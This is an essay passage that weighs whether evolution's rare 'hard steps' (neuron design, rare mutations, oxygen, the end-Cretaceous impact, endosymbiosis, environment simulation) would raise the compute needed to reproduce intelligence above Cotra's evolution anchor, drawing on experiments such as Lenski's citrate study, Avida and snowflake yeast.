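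The intelligence of octopuses and crows can't settle this either, because they and humans all inherited their nervous systems from a small worm-like ancestor that lived at least 560 million years ago. Eyes developed in many lineages with very different anatomy, but they all use proteins called opsins and share control genes such as PAX6, which the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had. Some equally obscure inherited trait may likewise have made large brains possible in several lineages, and that trait may have taken extraordinary luck to evolve.

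The organisation of the genome could also have been a lucky step. Shulman and Bostrom report Eric Baum's argument, from his 2004 book *What is Thought?*, that some developments relevant to AI came before nervous systems. Baum estimated very roughly that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, and argued that this was too few for evolution to have searched the possible genomes by brute force. Even 10^40 random guesses would be enough to find a particular DNA sequence only if it were no longer than about 66 letters. Something must therefore have made useful changes far more common than they would be among random sequences. Baum thought that the organisation of the genome was partly responsible, because it represents organisms in a form that evolution can search efficiently.

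If he was right, designers who copy evolution need a similarly good way to encode their candidates, and the anchor's 10^41 FLOP does not cover the origin of that encoding. They would not need DNA or its chemistry and might find a different encoding that works as well. But running evolution on a computer with a poor encoding could take far more trials than nature needed after the first neurons appeared.

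The compute needed to repeat evolution's luck in neuron design depends on how early designers can recognise a good kind of neuron. If only a complete evolutionary run could show whether a kind of neuron scales up, odds of one in a million would raise the anchor to 10^47 FLOP. If tests on small networks were enough, and each used 10^25 FLOP, a million tests would use 10^31 FLOP, which is negligible compared with the anchor. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could conceivably reach similar dead ends, but would find it easier than evolution does to abandon a design and try another.

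## If the step was a rare mutation, would it be cheap to find on purpose?

Natural selection can keep a useful mutation only after a copying error has produced it. A designer who already knows which change to make can make it, however long the mutation took to arise, but one who knows only that some change would work has to search for it.

### How long a population waits for one useful mutation

Suppose *N* single-celled organisms reproduce without sex, and a particular mutation occurs in each newborn with probability *μ*. Each generation then contains about *N* × *μ* new mutants. Most of their lineages soon die out even if the mutation is useful, because a single organism can easily leave no descendants by bad luck. In *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) put a mutant's chance of escaping this early loss at about *s*, its reproductive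 advantage as a fraction. A mutation that improves reproduction by 1% therefore disappears about 99 times out of 100. The average wait for one that survives is:

1 / (*N* × *μ* × *s*) generations

In a population of 100 million organisms with a mutation rate of 10^-9, a new mutant appears every ten generations. If the mutation gives an advantage of 1%, one in 100 of these mutants survives, so the wait for a surviving mutant is about 1,000 generations. In a population of 10,000, the wait would be ten million generations.

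A mutation that is rare in one population can therefore be routine in another. *Recurrent evolution of high virulence in isolated populations of a DNA virus* uses this formula, with an extra factor of two in the denominator, to explain how a more virulent form of a virus could have evolved separately in several places within about 10,000 years. Infections that produce more virus particles increase *N*, which shortens the wait for the next mutation.

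### When one change does not help

The wait can be far longer if an organism needs several changes before it gains anything. Biologists picture every possible genome as a point on a landscape where height represents reproductive success. The intermediates between two good designs form a fitness valley if they are worse than the starting point, or a plateau if they are equally good.

Populations can cross both without making all the changes in a single birth. Take a plateau with one intermediate. The first mutation brings no benefit, so the number of organisms carrying it drifts up and down by chance. Weissman and colleagues show that such a lineage has roughly a 1/*T* chance of lasting *T* generations, and that if it does, it will have grown to about *T* members. That gives it around *T*² opportunities to acquire the second mutation. A few lucky lineages therefore produce most of the successes.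 The chance that any one single mutant eventually leads to a successful double mutant is about √(*μs*), and the average wait is:

1 / (*N* × *μ* × √(*μs*)) generations

For the population of 100 million, this comes to about 3 million generations. The lucky lineage reaches roughly 300,000 members, still a small part of the population.

Harmful intermediates are a much bigger obstacle. If the first mutation reduces reproduction by a fraction *δ*, its lineage rarely grows beyond about 1/*δ* members under selection, or 100 when the harm is 1%. The wait becomes *δ* / (*N* × *μ*² × *s*), which is 10 billion generations here.

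The table applies the formulas to this population. The last column shows the wait if every change had to occur in the same birth.

| Changes needed | Harmless intermediates (generations) | Intermediates 1% worse (generations) | All changes in one birth (generations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3 million | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| 3 | 180 million | 10^17 | 10^21 |

Requiring a third change makes the wait about 56 times longer on a plateau, but a billion times longer if all three changes must occur at once. Multiplying the mutation rates, as people often do to argue that a trait is nearly impossible, can therefore greatly overstate the wait.

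Population size has a more complicated effect on these crossings. In a small population, a harmless first mutation usually spreads to every member by chance before the second one occurs. Larger populations produce more first mutants, but each is proportionally less likely to take over. These effects cancel, so the first stage takes about 1/*μ* generations, or a billion, at any population size below the threshold. Somewhat harmful mutations can also take over a small population, because selection there is too weak to stop them. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, found that when a direct uphill path is also available, the probability of crossing a valley does not consistently rise or fall as populations grow.

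In 2008, Durrett and Schmidt calculated how long small and medium-sized populations wait for two mutations, assuming the first is harmless. *Evolution of Complexity. Molecular Aspects of Preassembly* reports their result for a fruit fly in which one mutation disables part of the machinery that controls a gene and a second restores the trait. The wait is 9 million years, or 400,000 if the second mutation is mildly advantageous. Both figures are for one pair of mutations chosen in advance, whereas a real population benefits from whichever useful pair appears first. *Evolution of Complexity* nevertheless cites them as evidence that evolution by tiny steps is extremely slow.

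A designer who simulates evolution can also choose settings that differ from nature's. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, show that dividing a population into groups linked by occasional migration can speed up a crossing, provided each group is small enough for the intermediates to take it over by chance. Mixing genes between organisms can help even more. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations*, found that a little mixing can cut the crossing time by several orders of magnitude. But with a lot of mixing and clearly harmful intermediates, the time grows exponentially with population size, because mixing breaks up good combinations as soon as they form. The time a step took on Earth is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a search would need, even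 if the search copies evolution's basic method.

### Five changes on one planet

An invented example shows how differently the same rare event can affect nature and a designer. Suppose an organism with a genome of 4 million letters would benefit from five specific changes, but any cell with only some of them dies at once, so all five must occur in the same cell division. Each letter has a 10^-9 chance per division of changing to any of the three other letters. The planet has 10^40 cell divisions, which matches the top of Baum's range for the number of creatures that have ever lived.

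The chance of getting the five right letters in one division is (10^-9 / 3)^5, or about 4 × 10^-48. Over 10^40 divisions, the chance per planet is about 4 × 10^-8. (If the mutant has a 1% advantage and faces the usual risk of dying out early, the chance falls to 4 × 10^-10.) On average, it would take about 24 million reruns of the whole planet for the mutant to appear.

A designer who knows the five changes makes five edits. If the designer knows only that one set of five single-letter changes will work, but not which set, there are about 8.5 × 10^30 ways to choose five positions in a genome of 4 million letters, and 3^5, or 243, ways to change the letters at those positions. That makes about 2 × 10^33 candidates, and the designer would have to test half of them on average.

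The designer would still need far fewer than nature's trials, since the 24 million planets would use about 2.4 × 10^47 cell divisions, over 10^14 times the designer's 10^33 tests. Almost all of those divisions have no chance of success, because a cell with this mutation rate usually copies its genome without error. The designer makes exactly five changes every time and never repeats a candidate, so even a designer with almost no knowledge avoids most of these wasted trials. However, 10^33 tests would still be far too many for any laboratory.

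On a computer, the amount of compute the search needs depends on the test. If each test used 10^8 FLOP, about what Cotra's nematode performs in three hours, the average search would use 10^41 FLOP, the same as the evolution anchor. If each test used 10^15 FLOP, as much as one second of human brain activity, the search would use 10^48 FLOP, a compute multiplier of ten million.

Other kinds of partial knowledge reduce the number of tests much further:

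| What the designer knows or can measure | Candidates to test, at most |
|---|---|
| Which five changes to make | 1 |
| Each correct change gives a measurable gain when added in the right order | 60 million |
| The first gain needs two correct changes, and each later one gives its own | 7 × 10^13 |
| All five changes lie in one known gene of 1,000 letters, but only the full set gives a gain | 2 × 10^15 |
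| Five changes somewhere in the genome, and only the full set gives a gain | 2 × 10^33 |

The second row is small because there are only 12 million possible single-letter changes, and the designer goes through them at most five times. Evolution would benefit from the same gains. Even if the intermediates were harmless but not beneficial, a small population could acquire the first four changes by drift in about 12 billion generations. At one division a day, that is about 33 million years, or longer if some of the changes reverted.

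The per-planet probability can also be high when a designer would need a very large number of tests. Suppose 100 million different sets of five changes would all work. The planet's 10^40 divisions would then produce about four successes on average, so evolution would almost certainly find one. A designer does not have that many trials, and guessing sets of five would still take about 2 × 10^25 tests. Designers can therefore find a rare mutation with little compute if they know what to change, can measure partial progress, or can run tests that each take very little compute. If they have none of these advantages, the search can take a great deal of compute whether or not the mutation was rare in nature.

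### The citrate experiments

Biologists have observed the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* evolve the ability to grow on citrate when oxygen is present, both unplanned and when they selected for it deliberately. *E. coli* normally can't do this. It has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it uses that gene only without oxygen.

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations from a single strain of *E. coli*. Every day his group moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium, which contains a little glucose for food and much more citrate. Any cell that could use the citrate would have a large food supply to itself.

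For over 30,000 generations, no population used citrate. Then citrate users appeared in one of the twelve populations, making up about 0.5% of a sample from generation 31,500. They grew very poorly on citrate at first, and by generation 33,000 they had fallen back to about 1% of the population. Further mutations then made them much better at using citrate, and the population grew several-fold. By that time, each population had experienced billions of mutations, far more than the roughly 14 million single-letter changes possible in the genome. If one ordinary letter change had been enough, it would have occurred many times in every population.

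Zachary Blount and others in Lenski's group considered two explanations. The trait might have needed one extremely rare mutation that was equally likely at any time, or earlier mutations in that population might have made it easier to reach. The group had frozen live samples every 500 generations, so they could restart evolution from different points and see which restarts produced citrate users again. They reported three sets of these replays in 2008:

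| Replay conditions | Replays | New citrate users | Earliest starting generation that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original daily transfers, for about 3,700 generations | 72 populations | 4 | 30,500 |
| Plates with citrate as the food source, for 59 days | 340 plates | 5 | 32,000 |
| Plates with citrate as the food source, for 45 days | 2,800 cultures | 8 | 20,000 |

All 17 successes came from cells frozen at generation 20,000 or later. If the starting generation made no difference, the chance of a pattern this strong across the three sets would be below one in 10,000, although the result from the largest set was not statistically significant on its own. Lenski's group concluded that at least one earlier mutation had made the step more likely, an effect they call potentiation.

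The experiment did not establish how much potentiation raised the rate of mutation to citrate use. The original strain produced no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells, so its rate was at most about 3.6 × 10^-13 per cell per generation. The rate in later, potentiated cells was about 6.6 × 10^-13, with a wide margin of error. Potentiation therefore raised the rate at least twofold and probably by much more, but even the higher rate is hundreds of times lower than that of a typical single-letter mutation.

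The group later traced the trait to a duplication that placed a copy of *citT* beside a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present. A second mutation increased the output of another gene, *dctA*, which lets the cell recover a nutrient it loses while importing citrate. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that strains with just these two changes can use the citrate fully. But the trait apparently could not evolve this way until earlier mutations had prepared the cells.

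Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, suspected that the long wait was mainly due to the daily transfers. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as its only food, or with citrate plus just enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth. In the second setup they transferred cells weekly, so the cells spent most of their time with only citrate to eat. The experiments produced 46 independent citrate users. Some appeared after only 12 generations, and strong versions evolved within 100.

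At the citrate concentration Lenski used, 15 of 16 flasks of the common laboratory strain K-12 produced citrate users within nine weeks, compared with 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's strain. Five of those six flasks contained glycerol instead of the glucose in Lenski's medium. The citrate users from Lenski's strain also remained weak, because the strain has a defect that keeps *dctA* switched off. No strain without *citT* gained the ability to use citrate.

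Van Hofwegen and colleagues argue that daily transfers worked against early citrate users. Extra copies of *citT* are a burden while glucose lasts, and the slow-growing cells that carry them had only a few hours to benefit before the next transfer diluted them. They estimate that, without selection, the *citT* rearrangement and the *dctA* mutation would occur together in about one cell in 10^14, and they think Lenski's experiment had gone through close to 10^14 cells. Weekly transfers gave early citrate users more time to multiply.

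Counting generations makes their search look smaller than it was, because the flasks ran for weeks and mutations can occur in starving cells. The citrate-only flasks began with about 3 billion cells each. Even so, the search was far smaller than one that required both changes to occur by chance in the same cell.

Their experiment does not refute the replays. Lenski's group compared early and late cells under the same conditions, so the transfer schedule can't explain why only the later ones succeeded. Two of the three sets of replays also used plates where only citrate users could grow well, and the original strain still failed. Cells in the flasks may have done better because a small supply of other food every week let slightly improved cells reproduce and mutate again, but no experiment has tested that explanation directly.

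Lenski's group has continued to argue that the population's history mattered. In their later account, *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, cells in this population first adapted to feeding on acetate that other cells released. This change in metabolism made access to citrate slightly beneficial, whereas before it had been harmful. Large improvements of other kinds had also become rarer by then, so weak citrate users could survive the competition. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, nevertheless described the full set of causes as unknown, and no second population had gained the trait after 30 years. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that this is still the case.

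Part of the dispute is about words. Van Hofwegen and colleagues reject the idea that citrate users are a new species and stress that the trait used existing genes. Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, judged the argument more about semantics than science. The two sets of experiments are compatible on how much search the trait requires. It took 31,500 generations to appear, in one population out of twelve, under one set of conditions, but the same starting strain gained a weak form of it in half the flasks within nine weeks under another.

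However, Van Hofwegen and colleagues' faster search relied on knowing that the trait was possible, and they modelled their conditions on a 1982 experiment in which citrate users had appeared by accident. They also needed only to change how existing genes worked. Their result is good evidence that better selection can make a rare rearrangement common, but much weaker evidence about steps that require a new component.

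### What protein engineers can find

Protein engineers face the same problem with far more possible changes at each position. A protein is a chain of 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 300 has 5,700 possible single changes but about 5 × 10^16 possible sets of five changes. A laboratory can test all the single changes but not all the sets of five.

Directed evolution avoids most of that search by keeping partial improvements. Researchers mutate a gene at random, test the resulting proteins, keep the best and repeat. In 1993 the chemist Frances Arnold used this method on subtilisin, an enzyme that works badly in an organic solvent called DMF. By the third generation she had a version with ten mutations that worked 256 times better in the solvent. Because she could measure partial improvements, she needed to test only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^30 ways to make ten changes to an enzyme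 of that length.

AI models can now suggest several useful changes at once. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale published in 2025, learned patterns in natural proteins by predicting missing parts of them. Its developers used it to design new green fluorescent proteins. In the first round, they made and tested 88 designs. One was unlike known fluorescent proteins and glowed, though very faintly. Starting from that design, a second round of similar size produced a protein about as bright as natural ones, although 96 of its 229 amino acids differed from those of its closest known relative.

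Random changes on that scale would almost always destroy the protein. Training the model took about 10^24 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor, and there were fewer than 200 laboratory tests.

Hit rates have also risen for antibodies, the proteins that immune systems use to recognise targets. In 2025 Chai Discovery reported that its model Chai-2 had designed antibodies for 52 targets, with at most 20 laboratory tests for each. About 16% of the designs attached to their target, and half of the targets had at least one design that attached. Earlier computer methods typically succeeded with fewer than one design in 1,000.

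These hit rates come from a search that started with evolution's results. ESM3 trained on billions of natural protein sequences, each from an organism whose ancestors had survived selection. Its developers also gave it the arrangement of amino acids that makes natural fluorescent proteins glow. The 10^24 FLOP and the laboratory tests do not include the trials evolution needed to produce those examples, so they do not measure how much compute and testing it would take to find a fluorescent protein if nature had never made one.

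## If the step depended on an environmental accident, could designers reproduce it cheaply?

A step can be rare even when the mutations behind it are common. The planet may first need the right atmosphere, climate or mix of competitors, and most planets may never get them. The step's per-planet probability then mostly reflects the odds of getting those conditions, which don't apply to a designer who can set them directly. But simulating an environment takes computation that evolution did not need.

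### Did life wait for the planet?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (preprint 2024, *Science Advances* 2025) makes the fullest case for environmental timing. Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They must then explain why each candidate step seems to have happened only once, and why humans took 4.5 billion years to appear.

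Some steps may have happened several times, with only one example surviving. Between 90 and 140 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in photosynthetic bacteria, long after the ancestor of plants and algae had done the same. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out more than 540 million years ago, nobody would recognise its fossils as a separate origin of photosynthesis in complex cells.

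Other steps may have happened only once because the first success filled the niche, or changed the planet so much that the step can't happen again. For example, life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added it.

Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans mainly by oxygen levels. The table gives their estimates of how much oxygen each step needed, as a share of today's level.

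| Step | Oxygen needed | When Earth had enough | Share of Earth's history already over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | By 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier | Up to 52% |
| Multicellular animals | About 0.1–1% | Disputed, but probably not before 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago | About half or more |
| Humans | 53–59% | Reliably since about 400 million years ago | 91% |
| Industry based on fire | 88% | At about the same time | 91% |

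Oxygen can't explain when life or photosynthesis began, since both began before there was much of it. Mills and colleagues suggest that life could begin only after oceans had formed and meteorite impacts had eased, and that photosynthesis may have been possible only after the seas cooled or more land emerged.

Low oxygen explains well why humans could not have appeared in the first nine-tenths of Earth's history, but it explains less well when each step happened. Complex cells appear in the fossil record 300 to 600 million years after oxygen reached the level they needed, and humans appeared 400 million years after it reached the level humans needed. Something else must account for those delays, whether another missing condition, the time ordinary evolution takes, or a hard step.

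Hanson, defending hard steps in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that any one of the known steps might have had to wait for the right conditions. But he thinks that if there were no hard steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps between steps to be similar in length to one another and to the time Earth has left. Mills and colleagues themselves put the average gap at 0.84 billion years, with the longest only two or three times the shortest, and agree that this fits the hard-steps model.

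Hanson also asks why the universe looks empty. He estimates that civilisations visible from far away arise only about once per million galaxies. If the biological steps were easy, something else must be extremely unlikely, such as a planet forming with the right composition and orbit. Mills and colleagues allow for this possibility, but their model predicts that oxygen-rich atmospheres, and even signs of technology, are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Hanson replies that in that case a huge obstacle must lie between humanity today and expansion into space.

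Mills and colleagues note that astronomers have searched very little of the sky for signals, so the failure to find any is not surprising. This reasonably explains the lack of faint signals, but it explains less well why nobody has seen a civilisation that has spread across whole galaxies. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they accept that a version of it would survive if the rise of oxygen was improbable, because Earth would then have been geologically lucky.

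Who is right makes little difference to how much compute a designer needs, because an AI program doesn't need oxygen. Even a designer who simulated animals in detail could start with today's atmosphere.

Skipping the wait for oxygen would not reduce the evolution anchor much either. The anchor starts with the first neurons, roughly 600 million years ago, and oxygen was high enough for humans from about 400 million years ago. Even if low oxygen held up all progress in between, starting with enough oxygen would save only about a third of the anchor's 10^41 FLOP.

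### Did an asteroid make room for large brains?

Oxygen mattered because it powered bodies. An environmental accident would be more relevant to AI if it had created the conditions in which selection favoured intelligence. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago is one candidate.

The case for such an accident rests on fossil estimates of brain size relative to body size. In some older compilations, the largest relative brain sizes stayed flat or fell during the age of the dinosaurs and started to rise only after the asteroid impact. Perhaps the dominant land animals had left no room for more intelligent ones. If so, the rise depended on an impact severe enough to wipe them out but mild enough to spare the ancestors of today's mammals and birds.

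If the step depended on an environmental accident, the intelligence of crows and elephants is weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because both lineages benefited from the same accident as the human lineage.

The evidence for this is thin. It consists of one rise in relative brain size after one impact, and the impact changed climates, food supplies and body sizes at once. Relative brain size is also only a rough guide to intelligence. Octopuses would be a useful comparison, since the impact may have affected the sea differently, but their soft bodies leave few fossils.

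Even if the suggestion is right, a designer could cause an extinction without an asteroid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one planet in 10,000 with animals gets a suitable impact. Multiplying the anchor by 10,000 to account for this would raise it to 10^45 FLOP. But a designer simulating evolution could save the simulated planet just before the date of the impact, delete the dominant animals and continue. The last 66 million years account for about 11% of the anchor, so trying 20 different extinctions from the same checkpoint would bring the total to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, which is 3 times the anchor instead of 10,000 times. This assumes that the designer had correctly guessed that extinctions were what mattered.

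### Rewarding the intermediates

Besides removing competitors, a designer running evolution in a computer can reward the intermediate stages of a complex trait. On a planet, whether a half-formed trait is any use depends on what happens to live nearby and what there is to eat.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) measured how much this matters in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They used Avida, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population had 3,600 of these digital organisms. The ancestor was 50 instructions long and could only reproduce.

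An organism that could perform certain logic operations on strings of ones and zeros got extra processing time, and so reproduced faster. The hardest operation, called EQU, compares two strings and marks every position where they match. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU has 19 instructions. No single mutation in the ancestor could produce even the easiest operation.

They ran the experiment with three kinds of reward, for about 16,000 ancestral generations per population:

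| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler operations | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested more genomes, averaging 21.5 million different ones each, compared with 12.2 million in the populations that got every reward. The populations with every reward had one success for about every 27 million genomes tested. Those rewarded only for EQU tested over a billion without a success, so succeeding without the intermediate rewards probably takes at least 13 times as many genomes. It could take vastly more, because there are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of the ancestor's length.

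The rewards helped because organisms reused instructions they already used for simpler operations. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, a single mutation completed the first set of instructions that could perform EQU. The set included 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler operations.

Unlike nature, a designer can choose rewards that lead towards a target, as Lenski and colleagues did for EQU. One could object that this made the task easy, and they reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. For a designer, though, making the task easier is the reason to choose the rewards. The choice did not have to be very precise either. When the researchers removed each reward and each pair of rewards in turn, EQU still evolved in at least one of the ten populations under each arrangement.

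The designers also controlled the mutation rate. Some populations reached EQU through an initially harmful mutation followed by another mutation. One of these harmful mutations cut reproduction by more than half. Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, point out that Avida's mutation rate of 0.0025 per instruction made such pairs fairly common, though they would be unlikely in most real organisms. The experiment therefore shows how a designer can adjust the conditions of a search, but it is a poor guide to how long evolution would take in nature.

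EQU is also a small, well-understood problem. The researchers knew it could be built from simpler logic operations, but nobody has a comparably reliable list of the intermediates that lead to human-level intelligence.

### Selecting for the result in living cells

Biologists have used the same approach on living cells. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues reported evolving multicellular clusters from baker's yeast, which normally grows as single cells. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so each day the researchers let the culture settle and used only what had reached the bottom to start the next one.

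Other experiments have repeated the result. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes the same procedure in a yeast whose lineage split from that of baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. Each day, the researchers let the cells settle for seven minutes and kept the bottom 6.7% of the liquid. By the tenth day, after about 70 generations, all ten populations had evolved clusters.

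In *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity* (2023), baker's yeast took 19 days to form clusters when the researchers selected for settling, and formed none in the same period without this selection. The other yeast in the study formed a few clusters without selection, but they became common only with it.

Baker's yeast forms "snowflake" clusters when the loss of a single gene, *ACE2*, leaves new cells attached to their parents, according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (2023) reports that these clusters have evolved to become up to 20,000 times larger over 600 daily rounds of selection.

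Oxygen also affects this process. In experiments that Mills and colleagues describe, clusters grew much larger over many generations either without oxygen or with 72% of today's level, but stayed closer to their original size at 27%. A planet whose oxygen rises slowly may spend a very long time at levels that hold back the evolution of large bodies, whereas a researcher can set a better level from the start.

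These results don't make the evolution of animals look easy. Clusters of cells have evolved too often to be a strong candidate for a hard step, and yeasts may have an advantage because they descend from multicellular fungi. Snowflake yeast also lacks the specialised tissues of an animal. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* (2021) describes settling in a test tube as a way to select directly on size, which in nature might matter because of predators or other pressures. The test isn't meant to copy a natural environment, and this helps a designer, because seven minutes of settling can replace an ecosystem of predators.

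### Putting one organism inside another

The origin of complex cells is a much stronger candidate for a hard step, and researchers have begun to reproduce part of it. First, a bacterium had to get inside another cell, where it became the ancestor of mitochondria, the structures that release energy in complex cells.

Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, removed that obstacle by injecting bacteria into a fungus, *Rhizopus microsporus*, with a needle. They softened the fungus's cell wall and injected between one and 30 bacteria at a time, using up to 6.5 times normal atmospheric pressure.

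Bacteria that got inside the fungus were not always passed on to its offspring. When the researchers injected *E. coli*, the bacteria multiplied quickly, and the fungus walled off the infected parts. The researchers found no *E. coli* in the spores from which the next generation would grow, although their method could detect one colonised spore in a million.

A different bacterium, *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, did get into a small share of the spores. At first, only 6.3% of the colonised spores sprouted, compared with 63% of spores without bacteria. The researchers then grew the fungus for ten rounds, each time using a sorting machine to keep only the spores that contained bacteria. By the tenth round, 75% of colonised spores sprouted, a rate no longer distinguishable from that of uncolonised spores. The share of spores carrying bacteria also rose, from 0.01% to as much as 24%.

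The improvement in sprouting may be smaller than these figures suggest. When Giger and colleagues later repeated the original injection, 39% of colonised spores sprouted on average, with wide variation, so the first result may have been unusually low. But the fungus did adapt, since 88% of colonised spores sprouted when they put the original bacterium into the evolved fungus.

*M. rhizoxinica* already lives inside other strains of the same fungus, which gave the partners a head start. *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium* (Gassler, Giger and colleagues, 2025) therefore also tested *Ralstonia pickettii*, which mostly lives on its own and could not enter the fungus unaided. After three separate injections, between 3% and 11% of the colonised spores sprouted. The figure rose sharply in the second round and then levelled off. The researchers continued one line for 20 rounds,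 after which 42% of colonised spores sprouted, compared with 67% of uncolonised spores from the same round. The fungus had also weakened its defensive response, but it grew more slowly than before.

These experiments reproduced only part of what happened at the origin of complex cells. The fungus is already a complex cell, with a nucleus that protects its genes, so the experiments did not test whether a simple cell could have survived the bacterium's stray DNA. The bacteria also have not become anything like mitochondria.

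The researchers replaced two things that may be very rare in nature, a bacterium getting inside a host and a long period in which carrying it benefits the host. They used a needle for the first and a sorting machine for the second, and ten rounds of selection removed most of the harm to the fungus. If the main difficulty on Earth was getting the partners together and keeping them together, the odds of that happening in nature would be a poor guide to how many trials a researcher needs.

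### What if the environment is the expensive part?

All of these researchers used environments that took little effort to set up. Yeast grows in real liquid, so nobody had to compute how the clusters sink. A designer who evolves minds in a computer has to simulate whatever those minds see, touch and compete with, and the evolution anchor includes no computation for that.

Jennifer Lin raised this problem in a review of Cotra's report, which Ahuja and Schmidt summarise. Lin pointed out that rerunning evolution would take a complex environment and simulated bodies to connect the brains to it. She thought these could account for a significant fraction of the total compute, but did not expect them to be a technological bottleneck. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares the problem to training AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which required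 keeping track of the board as well as running a neural network. A Go board takes almost no computation to simulate, but a world that can produce intelligent life might take a great deal.

Nobody knows how detailed such a world would have to be. Sempere suggested two possible reference points: the video game *Minecraft*, which needs a computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and simulations of Earth's atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt assumed the hardware would run for 10^16 seconds, the length of time Cotra used, and got totals of 5 × 10^27 FLOP for *Minecraft* and 4 × 10^29 for the atmosphere.

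The second figure is too high for the model they chose. That model simulates a day of weather in about 25 minutes, using about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, so 10^16 seconds of simulated weather would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either way, the total is negligible compared with 10^41.

But these totals leave out most of what the animals would need. One game of *Minecraft* can't provide food and room to move for 10^21 worms, so it makes more sense to estimate the compute needed to simulate each animal's surroundings.

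If simulating the environment took as much computation as simulating all the nervous systems, the anchor would double. The environment would then get 10^25 FLOP per second, or about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second for every 10-by-10-metre square of Earth's surface, which is four times what running *Minecraft* takes. Divided among the worms, however, that is only 10^4 FLOP per second each. Giving every worm its own *Minecraft* would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP in total.

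At the other extreme, an online writer known as Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom. The calculation assumes 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to include other life and the environment, and uses one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP.

| Simulated environment | FLOP over 10^16 seconds | Compute multiplier, including nervous systems |
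|---|---|---|
| One *Minecraft* world | 5 × 10^27 | 1 |
| Hardware for an atmosphere model | 4 × 10^29 | 1 |
| As much computation as the nervous systems | 10^41 | 2 |
| One *Minecraft* world per worm | 5 × 10^48 | 50 million |
| Every atom | 10^60 | 10^19 |

10^60 is not a reliable upper limit. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per atom per second is far too low, since atoms interact, and they see no clear basis for the factor of a million. They also doubt that every atom in a human body mattered to the evolution of intelligence. Their own upper limit for the anchor, based on the energy Earth gets from the Sun, is also inconclusive, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process uses.

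The anchor might therefore also be too low because of the compute needed to simulate the environment, regardless of how lucky evolution was. Even if evolution succeeded on every planet, a designer who chose to simulate a planet atom by atom could never have enough compute to repeat it.

### Using tests instead of a planet

Shulman and Bostrom propose using graded tests of ability in place of natural challenges, so a designer wouldn't have to reproduce Earth's environment. These tests could also take far less compute per trial than a simulated ecosystem.

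Cotra likewise expected the environment to be a minor part of the total computation. In the game-playing systems she knew of, running the game took about as much as running the player, and she saw no reason for the game's share to grow. A system that learns from stored text or images needs almost no simulated environment.

This answer is convincing if people can write tests that only an intelligent system would pass. It is less convincing if intelligence evolved because animals had to deal with one another in a large and varied world, since a designer might then have to reproduce much of that variety.

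Recent simulations give some idea of what larger worlds add. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) evolved populations of over 60,000 agents on a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares. Each agent had a small neural network of 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers and passed a mutated copy to its offspring. Agents that found enough food and water reproduced and the rest died out, with no score to maximise.

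In one version, the agents started near water and could find food inland. Those that wandered onto land often died, which moved more and more of the food away from the water. An agent that could walk inland and find its way back would have plenty to eat. Bejjani and colleagues gave some populations a simple compass and others none. In the largest world, agents learned to make the trip in all four runs with a compass and in one of four without. Agents with a compass succeeded in every run in worlds of 256 by 256 squares or more, but less consistently in smaller worlds, where populations were more likely to go extinct.

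In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), project member Aaron Walsman explains that an early mishap is less likely to wipe out a larger population. So a designer who saves compute by shrinking the world may need more attempts to succeed. In this project, though, even the largest world took only about ten hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI.

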